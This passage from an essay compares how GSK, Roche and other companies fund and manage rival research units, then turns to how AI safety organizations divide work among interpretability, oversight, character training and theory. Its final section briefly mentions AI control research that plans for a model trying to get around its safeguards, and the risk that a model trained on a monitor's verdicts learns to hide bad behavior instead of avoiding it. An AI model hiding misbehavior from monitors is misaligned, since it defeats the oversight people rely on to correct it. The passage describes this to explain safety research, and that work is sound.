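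Whoever decides between the teams must also be able to leave both alone until the agreed test. A manager who can cancel the less promising project at any time will tend to do it early, when the ranking is least reliable, and the company will lose the second chance it was paying for. Fixing the test, its date and both budgets in advance reduces this risk. Roche did something similar within the crenezumab trials, where the independent committee's analysis was planned from the start.

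The results of a stopped project can still be useful. After gantenerumab failed, Roche continued to develop trontinemab, which joins gantenerumab's amyloid-binding part to a molecule that carries it into the brain. The atomic bomb project gave up on the centrifuge in 1942, but it later became the preferred way for poorer countries to enrich uranium.

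## How well internal funding contests choose between units

GSK's investment boards had to choose between units that mostly worked on different diseases. Economists call this kind of arrangement an internal capital market, in which headquarters, rather than a bank or the stock market, decides which units get money.

### Moving money to the winners

*Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources* (Stein, 1997) makes the best-known argument for letting headquarters choose. Headquarters usually knows more about the company's projects than outside investors do, and because it controls all of them, it can move money from one to another. A bank can refuse a loan, but it can't move money between its borrowers' projects. Stein called this reallocation by headquarters "winner-picking" and showed that it can create value even if the company can't raise more money in total.

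Suppose a company has $100 million for two research units, and each unit funds its best ideas first. The stronger unit would turn its first $50 million into research worth $100 million, and a second $50 million into another $80 million. The weaker unit would produce $60 million and then $40 million. An equal split yields $160 million. Giving everything to the stronger unit yields $180 million, but giving everything to the weaker one by mistake yields only $100 million. Compared with an equal split, headquarters gains $20 million if it picks the stronger unit and loses $60 million if it picks the weaker one, so it has to pick correctly more than three-quarters of the time to do better on average.

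That standard is hard to meet in drug research. Suppose a drug candidate from the stronger unit has a 20% chance of passing Phase II, and one from the weaker unit has a 10% chance. After each unit has tested five candidates, the stronger one will have more successes only 49% of the time. The two will be tied 34% of the time, and the weaker one will be ahead the other 17%. A panel that looked only at successes and tossed a coin to break ties would choose correctly about two times in three. Five tested candidates is also a lot to expect from 50 people in three years.

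GSK's panel knew much more than this, since it had read the units' plans and followed their work. It also moved only part of the money. If a unit's ideas get worse gradually, not suddenly as in the example, moving a little money is worthwhile even when the panel is right only slightly more than half the time. So GSK's cuts and increases of about 20% are easier to defend than its decisions to close whole units.

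Choosing the right unit can still do harm if people work less as a result. Brusco and Panunzi (2005), in *Reallocation of corporate resources and managerial incentives in internal capital markets*, model two managers who first earn money for the company, which then reinvests it. If each unit keeps its earnings, its manager has a reason to earn more. If headquarters instead gives everything to the unit with better prospects, a manager loses those earnings about half the time and otherwise also receives the other unit's money, which the manager did not work for.

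Suppose a reinvested dollar returns $1.80 in the better unit and $1.20 in the other, and each unit is equally likely to be the better one. In this model, winner-picking reduces the managers' effort by 40% and the company's final value by 28%, even though headquarters always picks the better unit. Winner-picking raises the company's final value only if the better unit's return is more than about 2.4 times the other's.

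The model treats a unit's future prospects as luck. Brusco and Panunzi acknowledge that competing for funds might make managers work harder if their effort could improve their units' prospects. GSK's units also didn't earn the money they spent, but they did build up data, compounds and trained staff, which GSK could hand to someone else, as it did with Solari's asthma research.

### Why money can drift to weaker units

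Headquarters may also have reasons not to fund the strongest unit. *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* (Scharfstein and Stein, 2000) considers unit heads who can spend their time on research or on getting job offers, for example by accepting needless speaking engagements. The head of a weak unit loses less by neglecting research, and so has more reason to seek other offers. The chief executive then has to offer that person something to stay.

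Suppose the head of a weak unit could take another job worth $1 million to her. She values running her unit at 1% of what it produces. With the budget it deserves, the unit would produce research worth $60 million, so staying is worth $600,000 to her. The chief executive could keep her by paying her another $400,000. Or he could keep her without a raise by moving money from a strong unit's budget to hers until her unit produced $100 million. If the strong unit's output fell from $200 million to $140 million, its head might still stay, but the company would lose a net $20 million in research to save $400,000 in pay.

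The chief executive might still choose the bigger budget. If he also cares about only 1% of the company's output, the distortion costs him the equivalent of $200,000, whereas the $400,000 would come out of money he could otherwise spend as he liked. Scharfstein and Stein expect the problem to be worst when one unit is much stronger than another. If both are weak, taking money from one only creates a second unhappy manager, so the chief executive pays both in cash.

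*The Cost of Diversity* (Rajan, Servaes and Zingales, 2000) offers a different explanation for why money drifts toward weaker units. Units often have to cooperate, and a unit with poor prospects may prefer a project that helps only itself. A 1998 summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, *The Diversification Discount and Inefficient Investment*, gives the example of Gucci's handbag and perfume businesses, either of which could damage the shared brand to increase its own profit. Headquarters can give the weaker unit extra money to make cooperation more attractive. If cooperation is worth $30 million and the transfer wastes $5 million, the company is still $25 million better off.

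Rajan and his coauthors predicted that companies would fund the best opportunities when their units were similar, but could fund the worst when the units were very different. Data on diversified American companies from 1980 to 1993 fit this prediction. On average, the diversified companies were worth 9.6% less than comparable companies with a single line of business.

Other economists dispute that evidence. As Brusco and Panunzi recount, Whited found that the apparent misallocation disappeared once she corrected for errors in measuring each division's opportunities. Chevalier compared how companies invested before and after they merged and found no change, which suggests that the internal capital market didn't cause the apparent misallocation. 39% of the diversified companies studied by Rajan and his coauthors were worth more in 1990 than comparable specialized companies.

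*The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms* (Hoang, Gatzer and Ruckes, 2020) surveyed 115 finance chiefs at diversified companies in Western Europe. Many said that division managers lobbied for money and submitted biased forecasts. The finance chiefs also said that they frequently moved money to divisions with better opportunities, yet often spread it more evenly than financial criteria would suggest. Their main reason was that people inside and outside the company draw conclusions from allocations. If headquarters closed a unit, for example, people might think it had given up on that field. Only about one in nine of the companies that received the survey answered it, and few of their investments would have resembled early drug research.

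GSK's contest was partly protected from this drift. Its units were of roughly similar size, and the venture capitalists on its boards had no need to keep unit heads happy. GSK also offered large cash bonuses, so it could reward people without giving them bigger budgets. But unit heads could find work elsewhere. Torsoli reports that Johnson & Johnson hired Peter Lebowitz, who had led one of the cancer units, and that another unit head, Jinzi Wu, left to help found a company. The outsiders on the boards also knew less about the units than GSK's executives did, and Stein's main reason for letting headquarters choose was its superior knowledge.

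### The threat of running out of money

Some critics thought GSK had left out the most important part of biotechnology, the risk of running out of money. A former GSK employee who had become a senior biotechnology executive told Senior that the next funding round drives much of what a small company decides, and that GSK "just doesn't get this concept of the ability to run out of money." GSK's units could lose their budgets, but the parent company would still look after their people and projects.

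GSK replied that its units didn't need the distraction of constantly looking for money, as small companies do. Biotechnology managers have to reach a valuation that satisfies investors before the next funding round, and investors' criteria can be fairly arbitrary. A GSK spokesperson added that threats were not helpful in a creative environment. Chris Viehbacher, who had left GSK to run Sanofi, thought a large company couldn't reproduce the threat of bankruptcy.

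Pfizer objected more specifically that fear of losing funding can push bad drugs forward. Art Krieg ran one of the units in Pfizer's federation and had been chief scientist of a biotechnology company that Pfizer bought. He said that a small company may have to get a drug into human trials by a certain date or lose its funding, but that a Pfizer unit at the same point would not apply to start the trial if the science didn't support the drug.

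Krieg's objection is plausible, but the evidence on it is mixed. In Guedj and Scharfstein's study, young companies were more likely to push weak cancer drugs forward when they had plenty of cash. A company that is running out of cash has to convince an investor that its drug deserves more funding. So the threat of bankruptcy may force a company to stop bad projects as well as tempt it to exaggerate their progress.

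GSK also tried to bring in outside investors. Its immuno-inflammation center couldn't find a biotechnology company with the program it wanted, so it set out to start one around the work of three academics in Boston. Venture capitalists would join in the second funding round, and GSK would buy them out at an agreed return if the drugs reached clinical milestones. José Carlos Gutierrez-Ramos, who ran the center, hoped to compare such external units with the internal ones in January 2012. The comparison could have shown whether it mattered that the external units could run out of money, but the units would also have differed in science, staff and pay.

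### Three years or longer

A contest also needs a date for judging the contestants. Mads Krogsgaard Thomsen, chief science officer of the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk, told Torsoli that GSK had chosen its date arbitrarily. "R&D doesn't work this way," he said. Because a drug takes about ten years to develop, he thought a company should evaluate its researchers when their product reaches a milestone, and make long-term choices instead of abrupt funding decisions.

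Patrick Vallance agreed that three years might not be enough to develop a drug, but said it was "a long-enough time to judge whether something is on track to deliver". He cited two early signs that the system was working, the drop in GSK's own experimental treatments and an internal survey in which fewer researchers were looking for jobs elsewhere. GSK gave no figures from the survey, and staff might have stayed because other drug companies were cutting jobs.

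Thomsen and Vallance were partly talking about different things. After three years, a panel can see whether a team has found a usable compound, hired good people and met its own deadlines. But a project typically takes about seven years to reach the Phase II trials that test the team's theory about the disease, so the panel usually can't tell whether that theory is right, and a unit that is on track may be developing a drug that won't work.

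GSK's choice of fields made this problem worse. Gutierrez-Ramos told Senior that he had picked fields that could transform drug discovery in six or seven years. A unit working in such a field would come up for review twice before anyone expected the field to have that effect.

Thomsen's alternative also has a weakness, because a team reviewed only at milestones can put off a bad result by taking longer. A company could combine the two ideas by holding regular reviews to check for delays and serious mistakes, but deciding whether to close a unit only after its main idea has had a proper test. GSK could have done this because it was able to intervene during the three years as well as at the end, but that also meant it could act too early.

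### Room to fail

The timing of a review also affects which projects people choose. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models a worker who works for two periods and can use either a familiar method or a new one. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but a success would show that it is better than the familiar one. If it fails, the worker can go back to the familiar method.

Suppose the familiar method succeeds half the time, while the new method has a 35% chance of always working and a 65% chance of never working. A worker with two attempts can expect one success from using the familiar method both times, or 1.025 from trying the new method first and switching back if it fails. Trying the new method first is therefore better for the employer.

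Now suppose the employer fires anyone who fails in the first period. Workers can then expect 0.75 successes while employed if they use the familiar method and 0.70 if they use the new one. They will choose the familiar method, so the employer will never find out whether the new one works.

Manso concludes that an employer who wants new ideas should tolerate early failure, or even reward it, and pay well for long-term success. Someone who fails first and succeeds later should earn more than someone who does the reverse. The employer also has to commit to this in advance and tell people promptly how they are doing. The threat of dismissal discourages novelty, but it also discourages people from doing nothing. Either effect may be larger, so Manso doesn't conclude that the threat is always harmful.

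By this standard, the old budgets that Witty made fun of had one advantage. A manager whose budget rose from 50 to 52 whatever happened could fail without losing funding. But those budgets didn't reward eventual success. GSK's three-year funding gave units more time than an annual contest would have, but a unit that spent those years disproving its own best idea would have had little to show the panel besides that negative result.

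The best-known test of these ideas, *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), compares two ways of funding academic biology. It studies researchers supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity that funds the person and lets them change direction. The institute appoints researchers for five years, is fairly lenient at the first review, and gives those it drops two more years of funding while they wind down. The National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder, usually gives three- to five-year grants for specified work and is less forgiving at renewal.

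Azoulay and his coauthors compared 73 researchers whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed in the mid-1990s with about 400 federally funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They gave more weight to prizewinners whose earlier records resembled those of the Howard Hughes group, then looked at how each group's output changed over time. The Howard Hughes appointment raised the number of papers by 39% and the number among the most cited 1% by 97%. Howard Hughes researchers also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited paper from before the appointment.

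The extra failures suggest that the researchers were taking more risks. The institute might have been good at spotting scientists who were about to do their best work, but that would explain only the extra successes. "The researcher has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished," Azoulay told MIT News.

The study doesn't show how long a drug company's review cycle should be. Howard Hughes researchers received more money and prestige as well as more time and freedom, and any of these could have helped them. They also wrote papers, whereas a drug unit can spend ten years on a popular theory and produce no medicine. The institute still held reviews and dropped people, so the results are better evidence for a slow and forgiving contest than for abolishing contests.

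A laboratory experiment by Manso and a colleague also found that people explored more and were more likely to find a better business strategy when their pay tolerated early failure and rewarded later success. The threat of termination could undermine this effect, but severance payments reduced the harm. Manso also cites Tian and Wang's finding that companies were more innovative if their venture capitalists tolerated failure. GSK put venture capitalists on its boards to make its decisions more rigorous, but some of them might have helped it most by teaching it to be patient with early failure.

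### Counting candidates

A panel that can't wait to see which units produce medicines has to judge them by something else, and the people it judges will try to do well on that measure. In interviews published in 2010, 26 current and former research leaders at drug and biotechnology companies described this happening in their industry. From the late 1990s, some large companies had judged research by the number of compounds that advanced from one stage to the next. Stock analysts rewarded companies with full pipelines, and companies rewarded research departments for the number of new drug candidates they produced each year.

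Corey Goodman, who had run Pfizer's federation, said that scientists were earning their bonuses by trying to hit numerical targets, and that many companies were putting too many drugs into human trials. Tachi Yamada thought the practice had moved the industry from innovation toward volume.

Judging units by how many candidates they send into trials can reward them for sending poor ones. Suppose a unit has four good candidates, each with a 20% chance of passing Phase II, and four poor ones, each with a 5% chance. If it sends only the good ones into trials, it can expect 0.8 successes. If it earns a bonus for every candidate it sends, it will send all eight and can expect one success. Its bonus doubles, but the company pays for twice as many trials and can expect only 0.2 more successes.

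Peter Corr, a former head of science at Pfizer, and Andreas Busch, who ran drug discovery at Bayer, still saw value in testing many compounds. Most drugs fail for reasons nobody can predict, so a company needs several attempts. But problems arise when the person who decides whether a compound is worth testing earns a bonus for approving it.

A fall in the number of drug candidates isn't a reliable sign that a research unit is doing well. In 2003, when Yamada led its research, GSK cited a rising number of compounds as proof that its reorganization was working. In 2011, Vallance cited a falling number as a sign that the next reorganization was working. A unit that stops good projects will also have fewer candidates, so the panel can learn little from the number unless it knows what the unit rejected.

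Two companies tried to make rewards harder to manipulate by basing them on judgments the scientists didn't control. At GSK, Yamada waited until a molecule had reached proof of concept, then asked a committee of leading scientists who had been essential to its success. The committee might name one to three people, who received a very generous reward. Pfizer's federation wanted to pay its scientists when someone else chose to spend money on their drug, such as a business unit that took it into late trials or outside investors who funded it as a separate company. Neither scheme could help a panel choose between units whose drugs were still years from being judged this way.

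### When a contest chooses well

Stein's model implies that headquarters may do better when it oversees a small and focused set of projects. One reason is that executives who are too optimistic about immunology will overrate every immunology unit but can still rank them correctly. If they compare immunology with psychiatry, the same optimism can lead them to fund the wrong unit. GSK's immuno-inflammation board, which compared four units in related fields, therefore had an easier task than a board comparing all 38. But related units are more likely to share a mistaken theory, so the company still needs some other way to divide money between fields.

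The early results also have to predict what will happen in patients. After inflation, it took more than $100 of drug research in 2010 to achieve what $1 had achieved in 1950, according to an article from the GoldLab Foundation. The article argues that laboratory tests became much faster over that period but worse at predicting how people would respond. A contest based on such tests will give the most money to the units that are best at passing them, whether or not their drugs would work in patients. The panel would do better to ask how often a test has correctly predicted results in patients, and to give it little weight if nobody knows.

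Unit heads must be able to report bad news safely, because they know things about their projects that the panel doesn't. That is another reason to promise them other work if they stop a project. The panel should also exclude anyone who would have to manage the losers afterward or whose own standing depends on a particular unit. This rule would have excluded Zhi Hong, who chaired the board that judged his own units.

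A company needs to know how well its panel chooses. It could ask each member to record an estimate of each project's chance of reaching proof of concept, and compare these forecasts with the results several years later. Projects that the panel stops produce no results, so the company would also have to continue a few, chosen at random from those narrowly rejected. If these did as well as the projects that narrowly won, the panel would have no reason to move so much money between the two groups.

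## What competition between units of one company costs

Units that compete for money have less reason to help each other, so a funding contest could do damage even if the panel always picked the better unit. But separation alone causes some of the problems that people blame on competition. Two units with safe budgets may still buy the same equipment twice or fail to share what they know, and abolishing the contest would not solve those problems.

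### Knowledge that stays inside a unit

The economist Edward Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, found a good argument for narrowing pay gaps when people's rewards depend on how they compare with their colleagues. People who gain less by coming out ahead have less reason to be uncooperative. Personnel managers often argue more simply that similar pay reduces conflict among workers. Lazear thought this was far from obvious, because narrower gaps may discourage the best workers.

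Competition for research budgets can also give a unit a reason to withhold results. Suppose one unit discovers that a family of compounds damages the liver, just as a second unit is about to spend a year on the same family. A warning would save the company $5 million. But the two units are competing for a $10 million budget increase, and each has an even chance of winning it. If the warning raises the second unit's chance to 60%, the first unit loses $1 million on average and gets none of the $5 million saved. If the increase were only $2 million, the warning would cost the first unit $200,000 on average, and ordinary goodwill might be enough for it to share the result.

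The number of rivals also affects how much a unit loses by helping another. Suppose one unit's warning helps another win an extra $3 million from a fixed budget, and the money comes equally from all the other units. With two units, the one that gave the warning loses $3 million. With four, the number under GSK's immuno-inflammation board, it loses $1 million. With 38, it loses about $81,000. Small contests between related units therefore discourage help the most, even though related units have the most to tell each other. But a panel also finds it easiest to compare units when they are few and related.

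Nobody records the warnings that scientists decide not to give, so withholding is hard to measure. *Social structure of "coopetition" within a multiunit organization* (Tsai, 2002) examines how knowledge moved between the units of one large company. ("Coopetition" means competing and cooperating at the same time.) Units with more social contact shared more knowledge when they competed for market share, but social contact had no significant effect when they competed for the company's internal resources. This may be because two units can both win customers from outside companies, while a larger share of a fixed budget for one unit leaves less for the others.

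GSK's units competed for internal resources. If Tsai's result applies to them, joint seminars and common coffee rooms would have done little to get them to share knowledge. But Tsai's study covers a single company, and an effect that is not statistically significant may still exist.

Tsai also found that units shared less when the company was more centralized. This challenges the expectation among supporters of integration that a single leadership will spread knowledge, though tightening control over separate units is not the same as merging them. Séran, Fernandez and Chappert (2024) suggest combining technical and social controls instead, based on a case study of a French banking group whose units both compete and cooperate.

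Scientists in Roche's two research units kept to themselves even though the units weren't competing for funding. Jean-Jacques Garaud, then head of pRED, said in September 2011 that he and his Genentech colleagues talked to each other, but not much about science. "We talk about life - books and movies," he said, in an interview that CHEManager quotes. The units' separation is a more likely explanation than rivalry, although CHEManager argues that having two units inevitably makes them rivals, and pRED's scientists must have known how badly their record compared with Genentech's. Roche also had a reason to accept some silence, because it wanted the units to think differently.

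Even units that don't compete may not know whom to ask for knowledge. *Knowledge Networks* (Hansen, 2002) studied 120 product development projects in 41 business units of an electronics company. It attributes the knowledge that teams got from other units to the combination of relevant knowledge in those units and a network of contacts leading to them. A company can provide such contacts without changing any unit's budget.

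Roche's drug and diagnostics units cooperated on diagnostic tests. A liaison matched Genentech's scientists with the right experts in Roche's diagnostics business, and each drug development team at Genentech had a subcommittee for diagnostics, according to Xconomy's *Genentech, Roche Find New Balance Three Years Post-Merger*. The melanoma drug Zelboraf works in patients with a particular mutation, and Roche developed the test that finds them. Ian Clark, Genentech's chief executive, said that regulators could not have approved the drug without the test. Cooperation was probably easier here because the two sides needed each other and a diagnostics team, unlike some drug teams, does not want to discover the drug itself.

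### Two bids for the same partner

Roche and Genentech both looked for outside drugs to license, often for the same diseases, so they could end up bidding against each other and raising the price for their common owner. Suppose each values a drug at $100 million and the best offer from any other company is $60 million. Either one bidding alone could win with slightly more than $60 million, but if both bid, they could push the price close to $100 million, and their owner would pay up to $40 million extra.

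Shortly after the 2009 purchase, Roche and Genentech each named a "single point of contact" for every disease area. The two contacts knew about all the deals in preparation. If both sides wanted the same partner, the contacts decided together which side should lead. If they couldn't agree, Richard Scheller, who led Genentech's research, and James Sabry, who led its partnering team, mediated. The final appeal was to Severin Schwan.

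Three years after the purchase, no dispute had gone that far. A Roche executive who had come from Genentech told Xconomy, "We coordinate our activities to avoid competition." Scheller described Schwan as an economist who left scientific decisions to the scientists, so both sides may have preferred to settle before asking him. A possible weakness of the arrangement was that both mediators worked for Genentech. But it also showed that two independent units will share sensitive information if it is someone's job to share it.

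Roche went further in 2018, when the head of its own partnering team left. Instead of replacing her, it combined the two teams under Sabry. Fierce Biotech's *James Sabry takes over global partnering for Roche* called this a reversal of Roche's strategy. Sabry moved to Basel and joined the enlarged executive committee (Roche, 2018). When he retired in 2024, Roche gave Boris Zaïtra, who already ran business development for the whole group, a new, broader role in charge of deals (Roche, 2024).

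A company with a single team can't bid against itself, but it also loses a second opinion. Before 2018, a biotechnology company that Roche's team turned down could still approach Genentech's. The contacts between the two teams had preserved that chance, because they only determined which team would lead when both were interested.

Two units of one company can bid against each other when they look for drugs in the same field and each can make its own deals, even if they don't compete for funding. GSK had less of this problem because its centers mostly covered different diseases. Its unit for outside research, the CEEDD, also looked for deals outside the other centers' priorities. In December 2007, for example, it bought an option on OncoMed's drugs against cancer stem cells, although GSK had a cancer center.

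GSK's partners had to put up with its reorganizations. Galapagos, a Dutch biotechnology company, signed a deal in 2004 with GSK's center for inflammation and respiratory disease. The CEEDD later took over the relationship, and José Carlos Gutierrez-Ramos moved it to his new immuno-inflammation center. Galapagos also had a separate deal with the infectious disease center. Galapagos's chief executive told Senior that he was happy with the latest move because the new center knew more about the science.

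### Credit for someone else's molecule

A unit that has to justify its budget may reject a good molecule because another group invented it. This "not invented here" habit also exists in companies without funding contests, but a contest makes it worse, since adopting a rival's molecule could help the rival at the next review.

Patrick Vallance was aware of the danger. "I think 38 silos is a disaster," he told Torsoli in May 2011, a few weeks before the first reviews began. He added that GSK did not have this, and that he did not want "a sort of bear pit". One of his remedies was to give a unit credit for inventing a molecule that another unit picked up. In the earlier example, where helping a rival costs a unit $1 million on average, the unit would help if it expected the credit to bring in more than that.

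GSK's policy of counting an outside partner's success as the unit's own worked in a similar way. Anacor's David Perry thought the policy explained why GSK's scientists were so helpful. They were available for weekly meetings and could offer his company a drug-resistant strain of bacteria or a screening test it needed. By 2009 Gutierrez-Ramos was claiming that half of his center's programs were external.

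However, his center had mostly chosen partners for work it had decided not to do itself. One of them, the German company Cellzome, was in effect the center's unit for kinases, a class of enzymes. Such a partner doesn't threaten anyone's project. A harder test would be whether a unit would give up its own molecule for a better one from outside.

Shared credit also works better for molecules than for other kinds of help, because a panel can identify who invented a molecule. If a scientist warns a colleague about a toxic compound, the panel may never hear about it, since the warning leaves no product. If two units both claim full credit for one drug, the panel will count the same success twice. GSK did not report how many molecules moved between units, and Vallance said the company still had to work on cooperation.

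The scientists seemed willing to cooperate. Alison Ford, who led biology in Roberto Solari's former unit, said they needed "cross-pollination" and didn't want to put walls up. Three units shared donated human lungs, which came mostly from the United States and arrived in Stevenage, England, within 48 hours. But a unit gives up little by sharing a lung, because the tissue soon dies and one team may not be able to use all of it. Sharing an idea is riskier, because it could help a rival win its next three years of funding.

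### Low morale and departures

GSK's change to smaller units upset many of its scientists. In early 2009 an executive with close ties to the company told Senior that morale was "appallingly low". Andrew Witty later admitted it had been "terrible", according to International Business Times' *Glaxo CEO admits R&D overhaul has been traumatic*. He added that many people in drug discovery had left, either by choice or because they were "not up to operating" in the new way. About a year after the upheaval, he said he was shocked by how quickly the new system had settled down.

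The best figure comes from Gutierrez-Ramos, who told Senior that about 30% of his group, or 75 people, had left, which implies a group of about 250. If the group lost a year of one person's work each time he had to find and train a replacement, it lost about a tenth of the work it could have done in its first three-year funding cycle. Gutierrez-Ramos called the process "painful but good" because it let him hire people who suited the new system, many of them from biotechnology.

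GSK had also closed several research sites, and in February 2009 it announced 6,000 more job cuts across the company. But most of Gutierrez-Ramos's 75 were probably not part of these cuts, because he was trying to replace them. It is less clear from Witty's remark whether the people who were "not up to" the new way of working resigned or GSK pushed them out.

The 75 had not lost their funding in a review either, since the first full one was still two years away. Some may have left because they did not want to compete, and others were probably tired of reorganizations. Zhi Hong, who ran the infectious disease center, said that many junior scientists had "change fatigue" and lacked trust after GSK had changed its structure several times. A former biotechnology executive told Senior that morale was low because GSK kept changing its plans, and that the company should give the new system ten years.

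The timing also suggests that the reorganization did more harm than the competition. If competition were the main cause, morale should have been worst around the 2011 review, but the internal survey that Vallance cited that year found fewer researchers looking for other jobs. The unhappiest people may already have left, though.

Hong tried to improve things by sending his whole staff a quarterly newsletter about the problems they faced. He also asked a small group of scientists to identify the cultural difficulties and work out how to discuss them with everyone else. Neither Hong nor GSK published evidence that either step kept anyone from leaving.

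Genentech's position within Roche was safe and its staff did not have to compete for funding, but many of them also lost their jobs. Roche's 3% workforce reduction in April 2024 affected 436 Genentech employees, and Genentech laid off at least 489 in 2025 (Fierce Biotech, *Genentech executes another round of layoffs, with 3 VPs axed*, 2026). Many of the 2025 cuts resulted from Roche's reorganization of manufacturing.

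### Duplicated equipment and unshared data

Separate units can waste money even when they get along. GSK limited this by running shared laboratories and late-stage trials centrally. In September 2008 it made an exception for cancer by combining the discovery units with the group that ran the clinical trials, partly to get information about patients' responses back to the laboratories sooner. The small units remained in place.

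Roche duplicates more. It spent 1.2 billion Swiss francs on its new research center in Basel, according to Citeline, while Genentech kept its own laboratories in California. That is about 670,000 francs for each of the center's 1,800 researchers. Roche would need to spend most of this even if it merged the two organizations, because the researchers would still need laboratories. The waste is limited to things that both sites buy and neither uses fully, such as a specialized instrument that stands idle half the week. Roche hasn't published a figure for this waste.

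Unshared data may be a bigger loss, since a second unit can use existing data at almost no cost. In 2018 analysts at Bernstein told clients that Roche could be more productive if it managed its data better, particularly by sharing more between business units. Fierce Biotech quotes them as saying that Roche talked a lot about using data from ordinary medical care, but that "it starts with sharing your own data".

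Roche has since set up a single computational group for gRED and pRED. On its recruitment page, *Computational Sciences*, Genentech promises "seamless data sharing" and AI models that draw on both organizations' data. This is a goal, and the page doesn't show how much the units actually share. Sharing models could also make the units more alike. If both use the same model to choose targets, both may miss the same drug. Roche could reduce this risk by sharing the data and letting each unit build its own models.

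### When to permit, contain or end rivalry

Julian Birkinshaw of London Business School, who spent five years studying internal competition, told City A.M. that the subject too often "conjures up images of turf wars among departments". Birkinshaw (2001), in *Strategies for managing internal competition*, treats it as something to manage. Birkinshaw and Lingblad (2005), in *Intrafirm Competition and Charter Evolution in the Multibusiness Firm*, consider one form of it, in which two units have overlapping responsibilities. For example, two groups may sell competing products or try to solve the same technical problem. They point out that earlier researchers said little about when such overlap helps or harms a company.

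By this definition, GSK's units hardly competed, although they bid for the same money, while gRED and pRED competed without bidding.

Nelson's reasoning about parallel research suggests letting units' work overlap until a cheap test can show which approach is better. Until then, managers can limit the rivalry wherever it costs money without producing new ideas. Roche's deal contacts, for example, stopped the two sides from bidding against each other but didn't interfere with their laboratories. A company should end the rivalry early if managing it costs more than a second approach is worth.

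Rivalry over money is most dangerous when the units' work has to fit together. The usual example is Sears, the American department store chain. Its chief executive, Eddie Lampert, split it into more than 30 autonomous units that competed for executives' attention and money, which City A.M. describes as internal competition going wrong. Department stores were struggling anyway, so competition may not have been the only cause of Sears's problems. But a store's departments share customers, advertising and floor space, so each can easily hurt the others. A unit working on HIV and one working on asthma depend on each other much less.

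A manager deciding whether to end a rivalry should also consider how the losing team affected the winner. Taylor (2010) studied high-technology companies in which a new technology challenged the one in their existing products. Most projects to develop the new technology fail when judged by sales. But they influenced the teams developing the existing products, so a project that never sold anything may still have been worth some of its cost.

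## How AI safety organizations house rival alignment approaches

AI safety organizations publish much less than drug companies about how they divide their resources. GSK, for example, told investors the outcome of its funding review. The companies that build the leading AI models name their safety teams and describe what the teams study, but rarely explain how they divide resources among them. The most detailed account of such a decision comes from anonymous sources at OpenAI, where a safety team was short of computing power rather than money.

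### Rivals and layers

Four approaches account for much of the work:

- Interpretability researchers study a model's inner workings to find out why it behaves as it does.
- Oversight researchers use AI models to help people supervise other models, including models that are better than people at the task.
- Character training tries to give a model values and habits that lead it to behave well in situations its developers did not foresee.
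- Theorists try to prove general results about AI systems, or about methods for supervising them.

A company can use all of these approaches on one model. It can train the model for good character, have a second model monitor its actions, and ask interpretability researchers to investigate anything suspicious. If training prevents 90% of the harmful actions a model would otherwise take, and the monitor catches 90% of the rest, 1% get through. If the monitor tends to miss the same kinds of actions that training fails to prevent, up to 10% do. A company whose character training works still has use for a monitor, whereas a drug company with one good drug for a disease may have little use for a second.

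The approaches become rivals when they need the same researchers or computer chips. Some also rest on opposite assumptions, which Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sets out. Researchers who align a model by repeatedly correcting its outputs tend to assume that current models are not very dangerous and would find deception hard. Researchers in AI control, a branch of oversight, plan for a model that is trying to get around its safeguards. Those assumptions can't both be true of the same model, so an organization that funds both kinds of work has some protection whichever is true.

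One layer can also weaken another. OpenAI says in a job advertisement, *Researcher, Alignment Oversight*, that it wants to train future models on what its oversight systems find while keeping those systems effective and independent. This is difficult because a model trained on a monitor's verdicts may learn to hide bad behavior instead of avoiding it. The people who train a model therefore have to coordinate with the people who monitor it, even if their budgets are separate.

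### Four organizations in 2026

Google DeepMind gives the fullest account of how it divides its safety research. Its AGI Safety and Alignment Team is the laboratory's main group working on technical ways to prevent an AI catastrophe. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) lists the team's areas, which include interpretability, "amplified oversight", control and monitoring, and theoretical work on what experiments can reveal about an agent's beliefs and goals. A newer area, Deep Alignment, covers how training shapes a model's behavior, including whether training on specially written documents can instill good traits.

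These areas use one another's results. The interpretability researchers built AI agents that show how a safety technique has changed a model, and several Deep Alignment projects have used them. Google uses tests from the monitoring work to assess the risks of Gemini, its main AI model. Deep Alignment also works closely with the teams that build Gemini. The safety team used to avoid this because it preferred ideas that might work on far more capable systems, and thought that Gemini's daily problems would take a lot of effort and teach it little about future risks. It now expects progress on current models to carry over to the systems that will speed up AI research.

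Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, puts character work in its Alignment team, along with other training methods, evaluation and oversight. A separate team works on interpretability, which Anthropic calls a foundation for AI safety. Another group, the Frontier Red Team, studies what the models could do in cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems. In late 2025 Arb Research listed 13 safety teams at Anthropic, most with a named leader. Arb spent only about two hours on each entry in its review, so the list may contain mistakes.

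OpenAI's safety teams have reported since July 2026 to Mia Glaese, now VP of Research and Safety, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that this would give safety work an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and products. Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less power to delay a launch. The Alignment Oversight team typically plans projects of three to six months. GSK's critics thought three years was too short, but experiments on language models can finish much sooner than drug trials, and a team's funding may last longer than a single project.

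The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government set up in November 2023, does its own research and funds other people's. Its Alignment Team examines promising approaches by sketching a safety case for each, an argument that a system built that way would be safe. *UK AISI’s Alignment Team* explains that the gaps in these arguments become research problems, which the institute hopes people in established academic fields can solve. Because each sketch shows what an approach still lacks, the institute can compare approaches without making their supporters compete.

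The UK AI Security Institute says its grant program, the Alignment Project, awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round, with a limit of £1 million each. The average grant was therefore about £450,000. The program's research agenda has many more questions about oversight and debate than about other topics. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* warns applicants not to read this as a ranking, because it mostly reflects what the institute's own teams and collaborators have worked on so far. Even so, topics with a detailed list of questions probably attract more proposals than those with a short one.

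Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are among the program's backers. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, Glaese explains OpenAI's support by saying that "we need independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches", meaning teams in different organizations.

### What the teams share

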